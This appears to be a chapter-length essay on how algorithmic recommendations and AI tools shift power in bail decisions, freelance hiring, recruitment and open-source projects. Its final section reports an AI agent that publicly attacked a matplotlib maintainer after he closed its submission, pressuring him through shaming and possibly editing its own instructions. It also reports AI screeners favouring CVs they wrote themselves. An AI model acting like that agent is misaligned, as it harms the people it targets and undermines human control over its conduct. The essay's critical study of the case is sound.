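In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied more than 130,000 Kentucky bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Within a day of each arrest, a court officer added up the defendant's points on a risk checklist and phoned a judge, who decided in a few minutes. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 to 24 high risk. The officer told the judge the risk level but not the points.

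Suppose a man already has a case pending when the police arrest him again (7 points). He has a history of drug abuse (2), earlier convictions for misdemeanours (2) and no verified local address (2). His total of 13 makes him a moderate risk. An earlier felony conviction would add one point and make him a high risk.

From 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. Officers counted points as before, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". Officers also now had to mention the risk level in the phone call, which had previously been optional, and this second change complicates the analysis.

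### Better prediction or less blame

Albright compares two theories of why a recommendation might matter, using a simple model of a judge who worries about her reputation. If she demands money and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether he would have behaved well at home. If she lets him go and he commits a crime, everyone can see her mistake. In the model, she demands money when

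$$p_d\,c_d<p_m\,c_m$$

Here $p_d$ is the chance that the defendant stays in jail if the judge requires money bail, and $c_d$ is how bad his detention would be for her. If she does not require money bail, $p_m$ is the chance that he misses a court date or the police arrest him again, and $c_m$ is how bad the blame for that would be for her.

According to the first theory, a recommendation only gives the judge information about $p_m$. Kentucky's judges already had the risk levels, so their decisions should not have changed. According to the second theory, a recommendation lowers $c_m$ because a judge who follows it can pass some of the blame to the legislature. Release without money bail should then have become more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk defendants.

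For example, suppose the defendant has an even chance of staying in jail if the judge requires cash bail, and she counts his detention as a loss of 2. Her expected loss from requiring bail is then 1. If she releases him without bail, there is a 10 per cent chance of trouble, and she counts the blame for it as a loss of 15. Her expected loss from releasing him is 1.5, so she requires bail. If the recommendation reduces the loss from blame to 8, her expected loss from releasing him falls to 0.8 and she lets him go, although her opinion of him hasn't changed.

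### Either side of the cut-off

Albright's first design, differences-in-differences, compares how decisions changed in low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, and in high-risk cases, which did not. Release without money bail rose from 31 per cent by about 15 percentage points, or about half, in low- and moderate-risk cases, with no similar rise in high-risk cases. This is the effect of the recommendation only if nothing else changed differently for the two groups. The records cover less than three months before the law, which is a short time to check that release rates in the two groups were moving in parallel.

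The second design compares defendants with 13 points and defendants with 14, who are nearly the same risk. The two groups had different risk labels, and those with 14 points more often had a felony conviction, so comparing them only after the law would be misleading. Because both differences also existed before the law, Albright subtracts the earlier gap between the groups from the later one, a method called differences-in-discontinuities. The table gives the gap in the rate of release without money bail, in percentage points, and includes the boundary between low and moderate risk for comparison.

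| Boundary | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk (label changes, and recommendation after the law) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low and moderate risk (only the label changes) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The second row helps to estimate how much the complication about phone calls matters. At that boundary, the label had about 80 per cent as much effect before the law as after it, which suggests that judges were already using risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases before the law. Part of the 6.2 percentage points at the upper boundary could therefore come from judges who had just started hearing the label. Albright calculates that this part is at most 1.6 percentage points, so the recommendation accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2. Only 16 per cent of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail, so the recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to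 40 per cent more common near the cut-off.

Earlier versions gave higher figures for the increase: 40 per cent in one draft of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* and 50 per cent in Albright (2024). The latest range is more careful, but it reflects only the uncertainty about phone calls. It is calculated as if the gaps in the table were exact, although those from before the law are noisy. The effect is also modest in absolute terms, at about five or six more lenient decisions per hundred defendants near the cut-off.

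Perhaps the most convincing check is Albright's separate analysis of defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk points. A judge would learn almost nothing from a low-risk rating for such a person, yet the rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

### Whether blame is the reason

These results are strong evidence against the theory that recommendations only convey information, but they do not establish that blame is the reason. Judges had to give a reason for overriding a recommendation, so some may have followed it to save effort. Others may have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or learned from the law how much the state wanted fewer people in jail. In an abstract for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright writes more broadly of recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions",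 which would cover most of these explanations.

Some evidence does suggest that blame matters. Albright cites reports that judges in New York City routinely told the court they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Blame can also discourage people from ignoring harsh advice. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who later killed people, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. A school therapist made a similar point by asking "you're just going to let them go?" about a patient whom an algorithm rates as high risk.

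*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Judges who follow advice to avoid blame would be expected to behave this way. But judges also tend to sentence more harshly as elections approach, so they may have been trying to look tough, with or without an algorithm's support. A clearer test would be whether, before an election, judges are also more likely to follow recommendations to release people.

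Blame is a social sanction that can help sustain a norm in Bicchieri's sense. An algorithmic recommendation can change which decisions a judge expects others to blame her for, without changing anyone's legal powers.

### Who gained power

The legislature gained the most power, because it chose how to turn scores into recommendations. About 90 per cent of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32 per cent without money bail. Albright calculates that a cut-off of about 4 points for recommending release without money bail would have matched what judges were already doing, but the legislature set it at 14. A cut-off of 2 would have made the same checklist a tool for requiring money bail more often. Legislatures had long used sentencing guidelines to steer judges in a similar way.

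The state agency that wrote the checklist also had some power. It gave 7 points for a new charge while another case was pending, so that one answer put a defendant halfway to high risk.

It is less clear that the judges lost power. They could still demand money bail from any defendant, and doing so took only a few words. If the blame theory is right, a judge who had always wanted to release more people but feared criticism in the newspapers could now do so more safely. Heitzig and Potham's measure would probably show no loss for the judges, since a judge could get the bail decision she wanted both before and after the law. The law changed which decision she wanted. The legislature's influence over defendants still grew, so one party can gain socially conferred power without an equal loss to another.

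In the 2024 draft, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants in the two groups were treated similarly. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail, even when the recommendation was the same.

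Most of this gap came from differences between judges. When Albright's analysis allowed each judge's response to the law to differ, the gap shrank by 75 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less. Albright suggests they may have expected the recommendation to protect them less from criticism, but the pattern was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for whether a county was rural. In any case, a uniform recommendation produced unequal results because judges were free to ignore it and some did so more than others.

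### How far judges complied, and for how long

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found a much weaker effect of the same Kentucky law when they examined how many people were released from jail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by 4, from 63 to 67 per cent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. The median judge overrode the recommendation about two thirds of the time. Some judges released more than 70 per cent of these defendants without money bail, while others released almost none that way.

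The 4-point rise is consistent with Albright's 15 because the two figures measure different things. Before the law, many defendants who had to post money could afford it and went home, so dropping the requirement saved them money but didn't change whether they were in jail. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. Albright excludes the offences this affected. A comparison that included them could understate the effect, since the people who still came before a judge would have faced more serious charges on average.

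The Intercept (2020) reported that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky's law, but that more than half of this gain had disappeared by early 2016. The state had introduced a different scoring tool in the meantime, which may have contributed to the decline. Judges may also have learned that the legislature's advice gave them less protection than they had hoped, or that nobody objected when their colleagues ignored it. Nobody appears to have asked judges at the time what they thought other judges were doing.

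In Virginia, a similar recommendation had almost no effect from the start. The state introduced a tool in 2002 to identify low-risk, non-violent offenders who could receive probation or another lighter sentence. Among offenders eligible for the assessment, the share who received a lighter sentence went from 34 to 33 per cent. The median judge gave a lighter sentence to only about 40 per cent of those the tool recommended for one. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan likewise found that judges varied widely in their use of risk assessments and were divided in their attitudes toward them.

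Virginia's judges could also have pointed to an official recommendation to deflect blame, but they mostly didn't, which is a problem for a simple version of the blame theory. Stevenson and Doleac think the way judges get and keep their jobs matters more. Kentucky elects its judges, while Virginia's legislature appoints them, and voters are more likely to notice a released defendant who commits a crime than a harmless one who stays in jail. In New Jersey, where governors who supported reform appointed the judges, the number of people in jail fell steeply after a bail law that included risk assessment. But the law also made many other changes, so we can't tell from the drop how much the appointments mattered.

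Kentucky solved the compliance problem for some cases by removing judges from the bail decision. Its Administrative Release programme, which Albright (2025) examines in a separate paper, applied automatically to eligible defendants between 2013 and 2017. Previously, judges had made the bail decision for everyone arrested. Such a rule changes the default procedure rather than the advice judges receive, so it can work without putting any pressure on them.

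### Whether overriding the algorithm helps

Whether anything is lost when a judge defers to an algorithm depends partly on what her own judgement would add. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges received scores for the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode about 12 per cent of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain.

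Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues get around this by using the fact that judges receive cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The most lenient judges release nearly everyone with a low score, and how those defendants behave indicates how the low-scoring defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. The team could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80 of every 100 defendants, they ask whether releasing the 80 with the lowest scores would have led to less trouble.

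The algorithm's recommendations would have led to fewer missed court dates and new arrests than the decisions of 90 per cent of judges. On average, the rate of these outcomes was 2.4 percentage points higher among the people judges released than it would have been under the algorithm. Nearly 70 per cent of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The 10 per cent who beat the algorithm apparently made good use of information it lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

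The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Angelova and colleagues treat this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright points out that fear of blame could also explain it, because such an arrest may draw public attention to lenient judges.

So if most of these judges had deferred to the algorithm's ranking, the city could have released as many people with less trouble. That is a good reason not to treat every loss of discretion as a harm. But the comparison holds the number of releases fixed, so it doesn't show how many people a city should release. A ranking can't determine that number, just as a credit score can't determine how many loans a bank should make. Kentucky's legislature changed how many lenient decisions it wanted, and a judge who disagreed with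 its cut-off was not making a mistake about risk.

Full deference would also waste the skill of the best judges. They were much less likely than other judges to have worked in law enforcement but otherwise had similar politics, experience and demographics, so a city could not easily have picked them out in advance. Angelova and colleagues found that one in ten judges could outperform the algorithm, and they could identify those judges only because judges were still overriding it.

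### Language models in court

These tools are all simple scoring systems that predate AI agents. An officer could read out a risk level in seconds, and a Kentucky judge could reject the recommendation in two words. A language model can also give reasons and draft the order, so a judge who disagrees may have to write her own order. That could lead judges to follow recommendations more often, although being able to read the model's reasons may also help them spot bad ones.

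American federal judges already use AI, but mostly not for decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports a survey in which more than 60 per cent of judges had used an AI tool for work at least once, most often for legal research. Only 22.4 per cent used one weekly or daily. The researchers contacted a random sample of judges, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), so the figures should be fairly representative unless judges who like AI were more likely to reply.

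In the largest experiment, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. One received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, with training in how to use it. Another received JudgeGPT with only a general course on technology and law, and the third received the course alone. Judges trained to use the assistant used it about four times as much as those who received it with the general course. A district with a typical share of these trained judges resolved about 6.3 per cent more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly.

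The judges mainly asked JudgeGPT to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, and the specific training steered them away from open-ended legal questions. Faster work and fewer appeals are good signs, but they don't show whether the assistant changed the judges' verdicts. Researchers could test this by copying Kentucky's accidental design. Every judge would get the same AI summary of a case, and a randomly chosen half would also get a suggested outcome.

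The effect of algorithmic recommendations would depend on which way they leaned. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that other leading models behaved similarly on that appeal. In a different case, neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

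These experiments put the model in the judge's place, so they do not show how a judge would respond to its advice. But if trial judges came to follow such models, precedent would probably settle more cases. Some power would then pass from trial judges to the higher courts that set precedents, even though no legislature had recommended it.

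## Hiring data on what credentials are worth

Kentucky's judges changed their bail decisions after the legislature told them what it recommended. Employers on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short online jobs, changed how they hired without being told to. They began to rely less on well-written applications within a month of the site giving many of its workers an AI writing tool. The site's records are some of the best evidence of how quickly a sign of competence can lose its value.

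### Why a costly application is informative

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an employer can learn about a worker's ability from something that is of no use to him in itself. Suppose an employer cannot tell which workers are able, and that a worker who sends an application tailored to the job can expect to earn 100 more. Writing it takes an able worker time and effort worth 40, because she quickly sees what the job needs, and takes a less able worker time and effort worth 120. She gains 60 by writing one, but he would lose 20, so he sends a generic application instead. The employer can therefore tell them apart by their applications.

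If AI cuts the cost of a tailored application to 2 for both workers, each gains 98 by sending one. Both do, so the employer no longer learns anything from it and has no reason to pay extra for it. Workers may still have to send tailored applications, because a generic letter now makes an applicant look unwilling to make even a small effort.

The signal fails here because the two costs become equal. Low costs alone wouldn't break it. If AI cut the able worker's cost to 2 but the less able worker's only to 110, the less able worker still wouldn't write a tailored application, and the able worker would save 38. AI could even make applications more informative, for example by helping a very good programmer who writes poor English. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows with a formal model that applicants' access to AI can either increase or decrease evaluators'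 mistakes. We need data to tell which happens in a given market.

### What employers would pay for tailoring

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. Each applicant names a price, between $30 and $250 for these jobs, and writes a short proposal. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, workers took about a minute and a half on average to read the job post and write the proposal, so the effort a proposal signaled was a minute or two of attention.

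To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, grade proposals on nine questions, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. Five questions, which counted double, asked how well the proposal addressed the particular job, for example whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered general qualities such as grammar and relevant experience. A proposal copied almost entirely from another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's grades were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' grades were to each other.

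They then estimated how much employers valued a high score, compared with a low price. The table shows how many dollars a worker would have to take off her bid to improve her chances as much as a one-standard-deviation rise in a score would. One standard deviation is a typical difference between applicants. Reputation is the site's own score, which depends mostly on past jobs and reviews.

| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
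|---|---|---|
| Tailored proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Reputation on the site | $27.96 | $46.24 |

Before ChatGPT, employers had good reason to value tailored proposals. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Proposals from the site's AI tool scored 11.9 out of 18 for tailoring on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT, but the AI proposals that workers spent more time on scored lower. Among workers hired in 2024, tailoring no longer predicted a five-star rating, though time spent, which employers cannot see, still did.

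The timing suggests that AI made proposal scores matter less in hiring. Before ChatGPT, three extra points for a proposal raised a worker's chance of getting the job by 30 to 40 per cent. The figure began to fall after ChatGPT's release and dropped to about 10 per cent after the site launched its own tool in April 2023. Other changes may also have contributed. The average job attracted more than twice as many applications after ChatGPT as before, which may have led employers to read them less carefully.

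Galdin and Silbert simulated the pre-ChatGPT market without written proposals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Average pay fell by 5 per cent. Without proposals, workers competed mainly on price, and able workers tend to need more money to take a job. Workers bore the loss, while employers were about as well off as before because lower pay made up for hiring less able people.

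These figures probably overstate what has happened so far. The simulation removes all the information in proposals, but employers still valued tailoring at $14.85 in 2024. The model also estimates ability from how long workers spend on their proposals and how much they bid, rather than from direct observation, so it would underrate a gifted programmer who writes her proposals quickly.

### Why honest writers lose too

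*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) looked more closely at the launch of the site's tool, using 5.8 million bids on 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured tailoring by how many of the important words in a letter also appear in the job post, and counted a callback when an employer opened a private chat with an applicant. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52 per cent.

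Employers could not see who had used the tool. The link weakened by 70 per cent for letters written with it, but also by 36 per cent for letters written without it. Some of the latter may have been written with ChatGPT instead. Still, it seems likely that people who wrote every word themselves lost some of the benefit of doing so, because others could now easily produce something similar.

The speed of the change suggests that employers changed their expectations before they had much experience of bad hires. Even employers who had not hired anyone on the site before the launch gave tailoring about 28 per cent less weight afterwards, compared with 51 per cent less among those who had. Cui and colleagues suggest that the inexperienced employers may have heard about AI in the news or noticed how many polished letters they were getting. They did not ask employers what they believed, so this is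 a guess. If it is right, these employers were reacting to what they thought applicants were doing, rather than copying one another as the landlords in the inspector's town did.

Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work, or in what workers earned. The steady hiring rate is only weak evidence against the simulation, because the simulated rate fell by just 1.5 per cent even with no proposals at all, and a market can fill as many jobs as before with different people. The unchanged earnings are harder to reconcile with the simulated fall in pay, though tailoring had lost only part of its value and the data end five months after the launch.

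Recruiters at large firms may read letters differently from someone who needs a website fixed. In *Labor Market Signals*, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in February 2026, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students at two Dutch universities spend about an hour writing to one of four multinational firms. Only some of the students could use ChatGPT 3.5. Recruiters from the firms, who did not know this, gave the ChatGPT group's letters slightly higher marks, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Weaker letters gained most. The students' chances of an interview did not clearly improve, apparently because ChatGPT helped mainly with openings and endings, while the recruiters cared about motivation and clarity.

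In a second experiment, 401 other recruiters each graded five letters from a pool of twelve. When asked which ones ChatGPT had helped with, they were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Some recruiters were told which letters ChatGPT had helped with, while others were told only that it had helped with some. The first group gave the best human-written letters higher marks and was more willing to interview their writers, but did not give the AI-assisted letters lower marks.

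Recruiters who knew which letters were human-written rated the best of those only slightly higher than recruiters who had heard nothing about ChatGPT did, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Suspicion that ChatGPT had written them may have lowered the value of good letters, and knowing who wrote them may have restored it. This may be a better explanation than a preference for human writing, but the evidence for either is thin, because only two of the twelve letters were both human-written and in the top group.

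An applicant can't easily prove that she wrote her letter, since anyone can claim to have done so. She needs someone the employer trusts to vouch for her, such as an invigilator who watched her write it.

### Platforms, degrees and referees

On Freelancer.com, much of the influence that letters lost went to the site's own records. Galdin and Silbert's figure for reputation's influence rose by about two thirds. Cui and colleagues found that the link between reputation and callbacks became 22 per cent stronger, though its link with final job offers did not clearly change. The company calculates reputation scores with a private formula and uses the scores to decide whose bids employers see first. It also offered the writing tool to members on its more expensive plans. Its ranking now matters more than it did, though nothing suggests that the company set out to make letters less useful.

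This hurts newcomers. In Galdin and Silbert's sample from after ChatGPT's release, 84 per cent of workers had never been hired through the site when they applied. These workers can still write good proposals, but a good proposal used to be one of the few ways they could stand out. Established workers still have their reviews, at least while they stay on the site. Cui and colleagues warn that first-time job seekers and university applicants elsewhere may have no such record.

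By Spence's logic, expensive degrees should also become more valuable to their holders, because AI has not reduced the time or money that three years of study takes. But it may have made coursework easier to fake, which would make grades a less reliable sign of a graduate's ability. None of the studies above tested whether employers now give degrees more weight.

The evidence on recommendations is better. Judd Kessler, an economist at the Wharton School, describes in Knowledge at Wharton an experiment in which he and Sara Heller gave randomly chosen young people a short letter of recommendation from their summer job supervisor. The letters raised their employment by 4.5 per cent over the next year and their earnings by 4.9 per cent over four years. Kessler also argues there that such letters will keep their value even if AI drafts them, because bad recommendations would damage the referee's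 reputation. If he is right, supervisors gain power over the people who work for them, because a teenager who falls out with her manager can no longer make up for a missing reference with an excellent cover letter.

Employers could also let newcomers show what they can do. In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* (Tuck School of Business), Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. This would cost employers more than reading a cover letter, which may be why many are turning to AI systems that test applicants.

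### AI interviewers

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest experiment on such systems, run at a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, the experiment randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent followed the same guide as the human interviewers and told applicants that it was an AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standard test of language and analytical skills.

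Of the applicants interviewed by AI, 9.73 per cent got an offer, compared with 8.70 per cent of those interviewed by a human. They were also 17 per cent more likely to start the job and stay for a month. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would do worse. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired were no less productive, and they attribute the gain to interviews that varied less from one applicant to the next.

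When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78 per cent picked the AI. Reports of gender discrimination fell from about 6 to 3 per cent when an AI asked the questions. But 5 per cent of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and 7 per cent of the AI interviews had technical faults. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews.

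The recruiters still had the last word, but they used it differently. With applicants whom the AI had interviewed, they gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test. Whoever designs that test therefore gained some influence, although no rule about hiring had changed. It isn't certain that AI was the reason. Recruiters judged human interviews that they had conducted themselves, but had to judge the AI interviews from a record. A recruiter might also rely more on test scores when reviewing a colleague's interview, and the experiment had no group that would show this. (After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm.)

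*Better Together* (2025) reports two smaller field experiments in which AI interviews helped recruiters decide whom to shortlist. Candidates on these shortlists passed the final human interview 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often than candidates shortlisted from CVs alone. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect could be much smaller. AI interviews improved predictions most for junior candidates, whose CVs contain the least information. This could partly make up for what newcomers lose when letters stop being informative.

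In a way, these interviews bring back Spence's costly signal. Candidates have to give up time to talk to the machine, and in *Better Together*, whether they finished the interview seemed to depend more on how much they wanted a job than on how well they would have done. But the employer now chooses the signal, even though it takes the applicant's time. Employers who had to pay a human interviewer for each conversation had a reason to limit how many candidates they asked to interview, and an AI interviewer largely removes that reason.

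AI can also judge applicants. According to *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), employers now widely use algorithms to assess recorded interview answers. An applicant rejected by such a system may never reach a person she could persuade. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies in which applicants thought better of an organisation if a human manager reviewed the AI's rejection, but this finding doesn't show how often the manager changed the result.

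### Models that prefer their own writing

An AI screener may favour applicants who used the same model to write their CVs, which has nothing to do with the job. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI became common and had several language models produce their own versions. When the same models then compared the CVs, most of them strongly favoured their own version over the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the screener's model were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

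Abbas Nejad and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT gave higher scores to the letters it had helped with, although nobody had told it which ones they were. So employers who leave the reading to a language model may unknowingly reward polish that they might learn to ignore if they read the letters themselves.

If applicants work this out, they have a reason to use the same model as the employer, and its maker gains customers as well as influence over what a good CV looks like. The results only partly support this worry. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, rated its own CVs above those written by other models, but OpenAI's GPT-4o did not consistently favour its own. An applicant screened by GPT-4o might therefore do as well with another AI model. The bias is also fairly easy to reduce. Telling the screener to ignore who wrote a CV, or having it vote together with smaller models, cut its preference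 for its own CVs over human-written ones by 17 to 63 per cent. Xu and colleagues tested models that are now well out of date, and they simulated the shortlists, so nobody can say how many real applicants have lost an interview this way.

### Credentials that inform and licences that permit

Cover letters, references and most diplomas help applicants by shaping what an employer believes about them. A licence can do this too, but it also gives its holder a legal right to do certain work. A hospital that already knew exactly how skilled every applicant was could ignore their letters and references, but it would still have to hire a licensed surgeon, because the law forbids anyone else to operate.

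Suppose a licence adds 100 to a surgeon's pay, 30 because it reassures hospitals about her skill and 70 because the law keeps unlicensed competitors out. AI could reduce the 30. If surgeons qualified partly through essays written at home, the licence would become weaker evidence of skill because AI could write the essays. Hospitals would also rely on the licence less if their own AI tests measured skill better. Neither change would affect the 70, which would shrink only if a legislature, regulator or court changed who may operate, for instance by allowing AI systems to do licensed work.

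Many credentials have power partly because the law requires them and partly because they provide information, and their holders may not know how much of that power comes from the law until they have lost the rest. The shop inspector lost her say over loans because the bank wanted her certificate only for information, and it found another source in the AI score. If the law had also barred bakeries from opening without a certificate, the bank could still have switched to the score, but the baker would still have needed the inspector's certificate to open.

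## Observations of AI agents and assistants in use

The maintainers of an open-source software project, whose code anyone can read and copy, decide who may contribute to it. No licensing law governs these decisions, which hold largely because contributors accept them. In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked one such decision. The records it left make this one of the clearest cases so far of an agent opposing a gatekeeping norm.

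### The matplotlib dispute

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. He had found a way to make a small part of it run faster. Instead of making the change himself, he wrote it up as a task for beginners and labelled it "good first issue". Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the write-up took him longer than the change would have, but it would let a newcomer learn how the project works by solving a real problem with little at stake.

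An AI agent with an account named MJ Rathbun then submitted a solution. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model carry out tasks with little supervision. By the agent's own measurements, the new code cut the running time of one operation by 36 per cent, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the submission without reviewing the code, saying that the agent's website identified it as an AI and that the task was for human contributors.

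Within two hours of submitting the code, the agent published a blog post accusing the maintainer of gatekeeping and prejudice. It had searched his earlier contributions, found that the project had accepted a 25 per cent speed-up from him, and presented this as hypocrisy. It also linked to the post in the closed discussion. A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists possible next steps, including an appeal to the other maintainers and a record of future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

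Another maintainer explained in the discussion why the project reserves some tasks for newcomers, and Shambaugh replied that a post like the agent's was a wholly inappropriate response to a closed submission. Mossdorf reports in *WTF* that the agent published an apology a day after the attack and promised to read project guidelines more carefully. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to accept from anyone, so an appeal would probably have failed.

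### Two norms for one decision

Shambaugh's refusal followed a norm that people may reserve some tasks for people. In its posts, the agent appealed to another norm, that reviewers should judge only the code and ignore who wrote it. Many programmers would agree with that norm, which helps explain why the posts persuaded some readers. If matplotlib had turned a student away because of her nationality, nearly everyone would have taken her side. The agent also called its own rejection discrimination. The comparison holds only if an agent counts as a contributor in the way a student does, and the project had never given agents that status.

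Shambaugh makes a similar distinction in an interview with Weiss in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (2026). He agrees that rejecting a person for the class they belong to would be bad, and is glad when people protest against it, but he doesn't think the same standard applies to a machine playing a role.

The task's value also differs under the two norms. If only the code matters, the task's only value is the few microseconds the change saves, and it doesn't matter who makes it. The maintainers valued the task more as a way for beginners to learn. If agents completed every beginner's task within hours, beginners could still submit code, but they would lose the easiest way to start contributing. Some years later, the project might also lack people who know it well enough to review the agents' submissions.

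The maintainers would also have rejected the same work from a beginner, which weakens their argument. But the beginner would at least have learned something from the review, and might have come back with something better.

The agent could not add its code to matplotlib without a maintainer's approval, so it tried to make refusal more unpleasant. In Bicchieri's terms, its post targeted normative expectations. A maintainer who expects strangers to call him a bigot for reserving tasks for humans may stop reserving them, much as a Kentucky judge may have released more defendants once she expected less blame for it. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to the agent's blog rather than to his account or the original discussion. His estimate is an impression of comments about himself, and most of the commenters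 probably don't maintain software. Nobody seems to have surveyed maintainers to find out whether they have become more reluctant to turn agents away.

Matplotlib's written rules on AI contributions have become stricter. An early version of its *Contributing guide* only advised caution about posting AI output as comments. A November 2025 draft on a copy of Matplotlib's site forbade such comments but still did not mention agents. The later guide bars agents from interacting with the project directly and warns that maintainers will close AI-generated submissions for beginners' tasks. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, a related Python library, also forbids agents to submit code autonomously, and the Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* rejects AI-generated solutions to beginners' tasks.

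The dispute may not have caused any of this. Matplotlib's policy was getting stricter before the agent arrived, and Shambaugh wrote at the time that the project already required human involvement in new code. The explicit ban on agents was in place by 23 February, twelve days after the attack, and possibly earlier. Members of Apache NuttX, an open-source operating system, began voting that day on whether to copy the policy.

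Some people in the NuttX vote also supported the agent's side of the argument. Jehudi (2026) wrote to the project's mailing list that the ban on agents was too strict, called automatic submission "a next natural step" and proposed wording aimed at low-value contributions. If open-source projects do come to judge only the code, people like Jehudi will probably have contributed more to that change than any agent's blog post, because they have votes and colleagues who know them.

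### What the operator did

The person running the agent came forward anonymously about a week after the attack. They said they had set it up as a kind of social experiment, to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about the work. Their messages to it were usually five to ten words long, and they told it to answer comments without checking with them first. They said they had not ordered the post or read it before it appeared, and that afterwards they told the agent only to act more professionally. They kept the agent running for six more days.

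The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down, to champion free speech and not to be an asshole, along with a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God". The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was only pretending to be an AI. His best evidence is a log of the account's public activity. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and Shambaugh found that it published the attack 8 hours in. This makes it very unlikely that a person typed everything, but the operator could still have given one short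 instruction to retaliate, and no log of the operator's messages is public. Willison (2026), in a post also called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thinks an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but notes that an operator could just as easily have prompted it.

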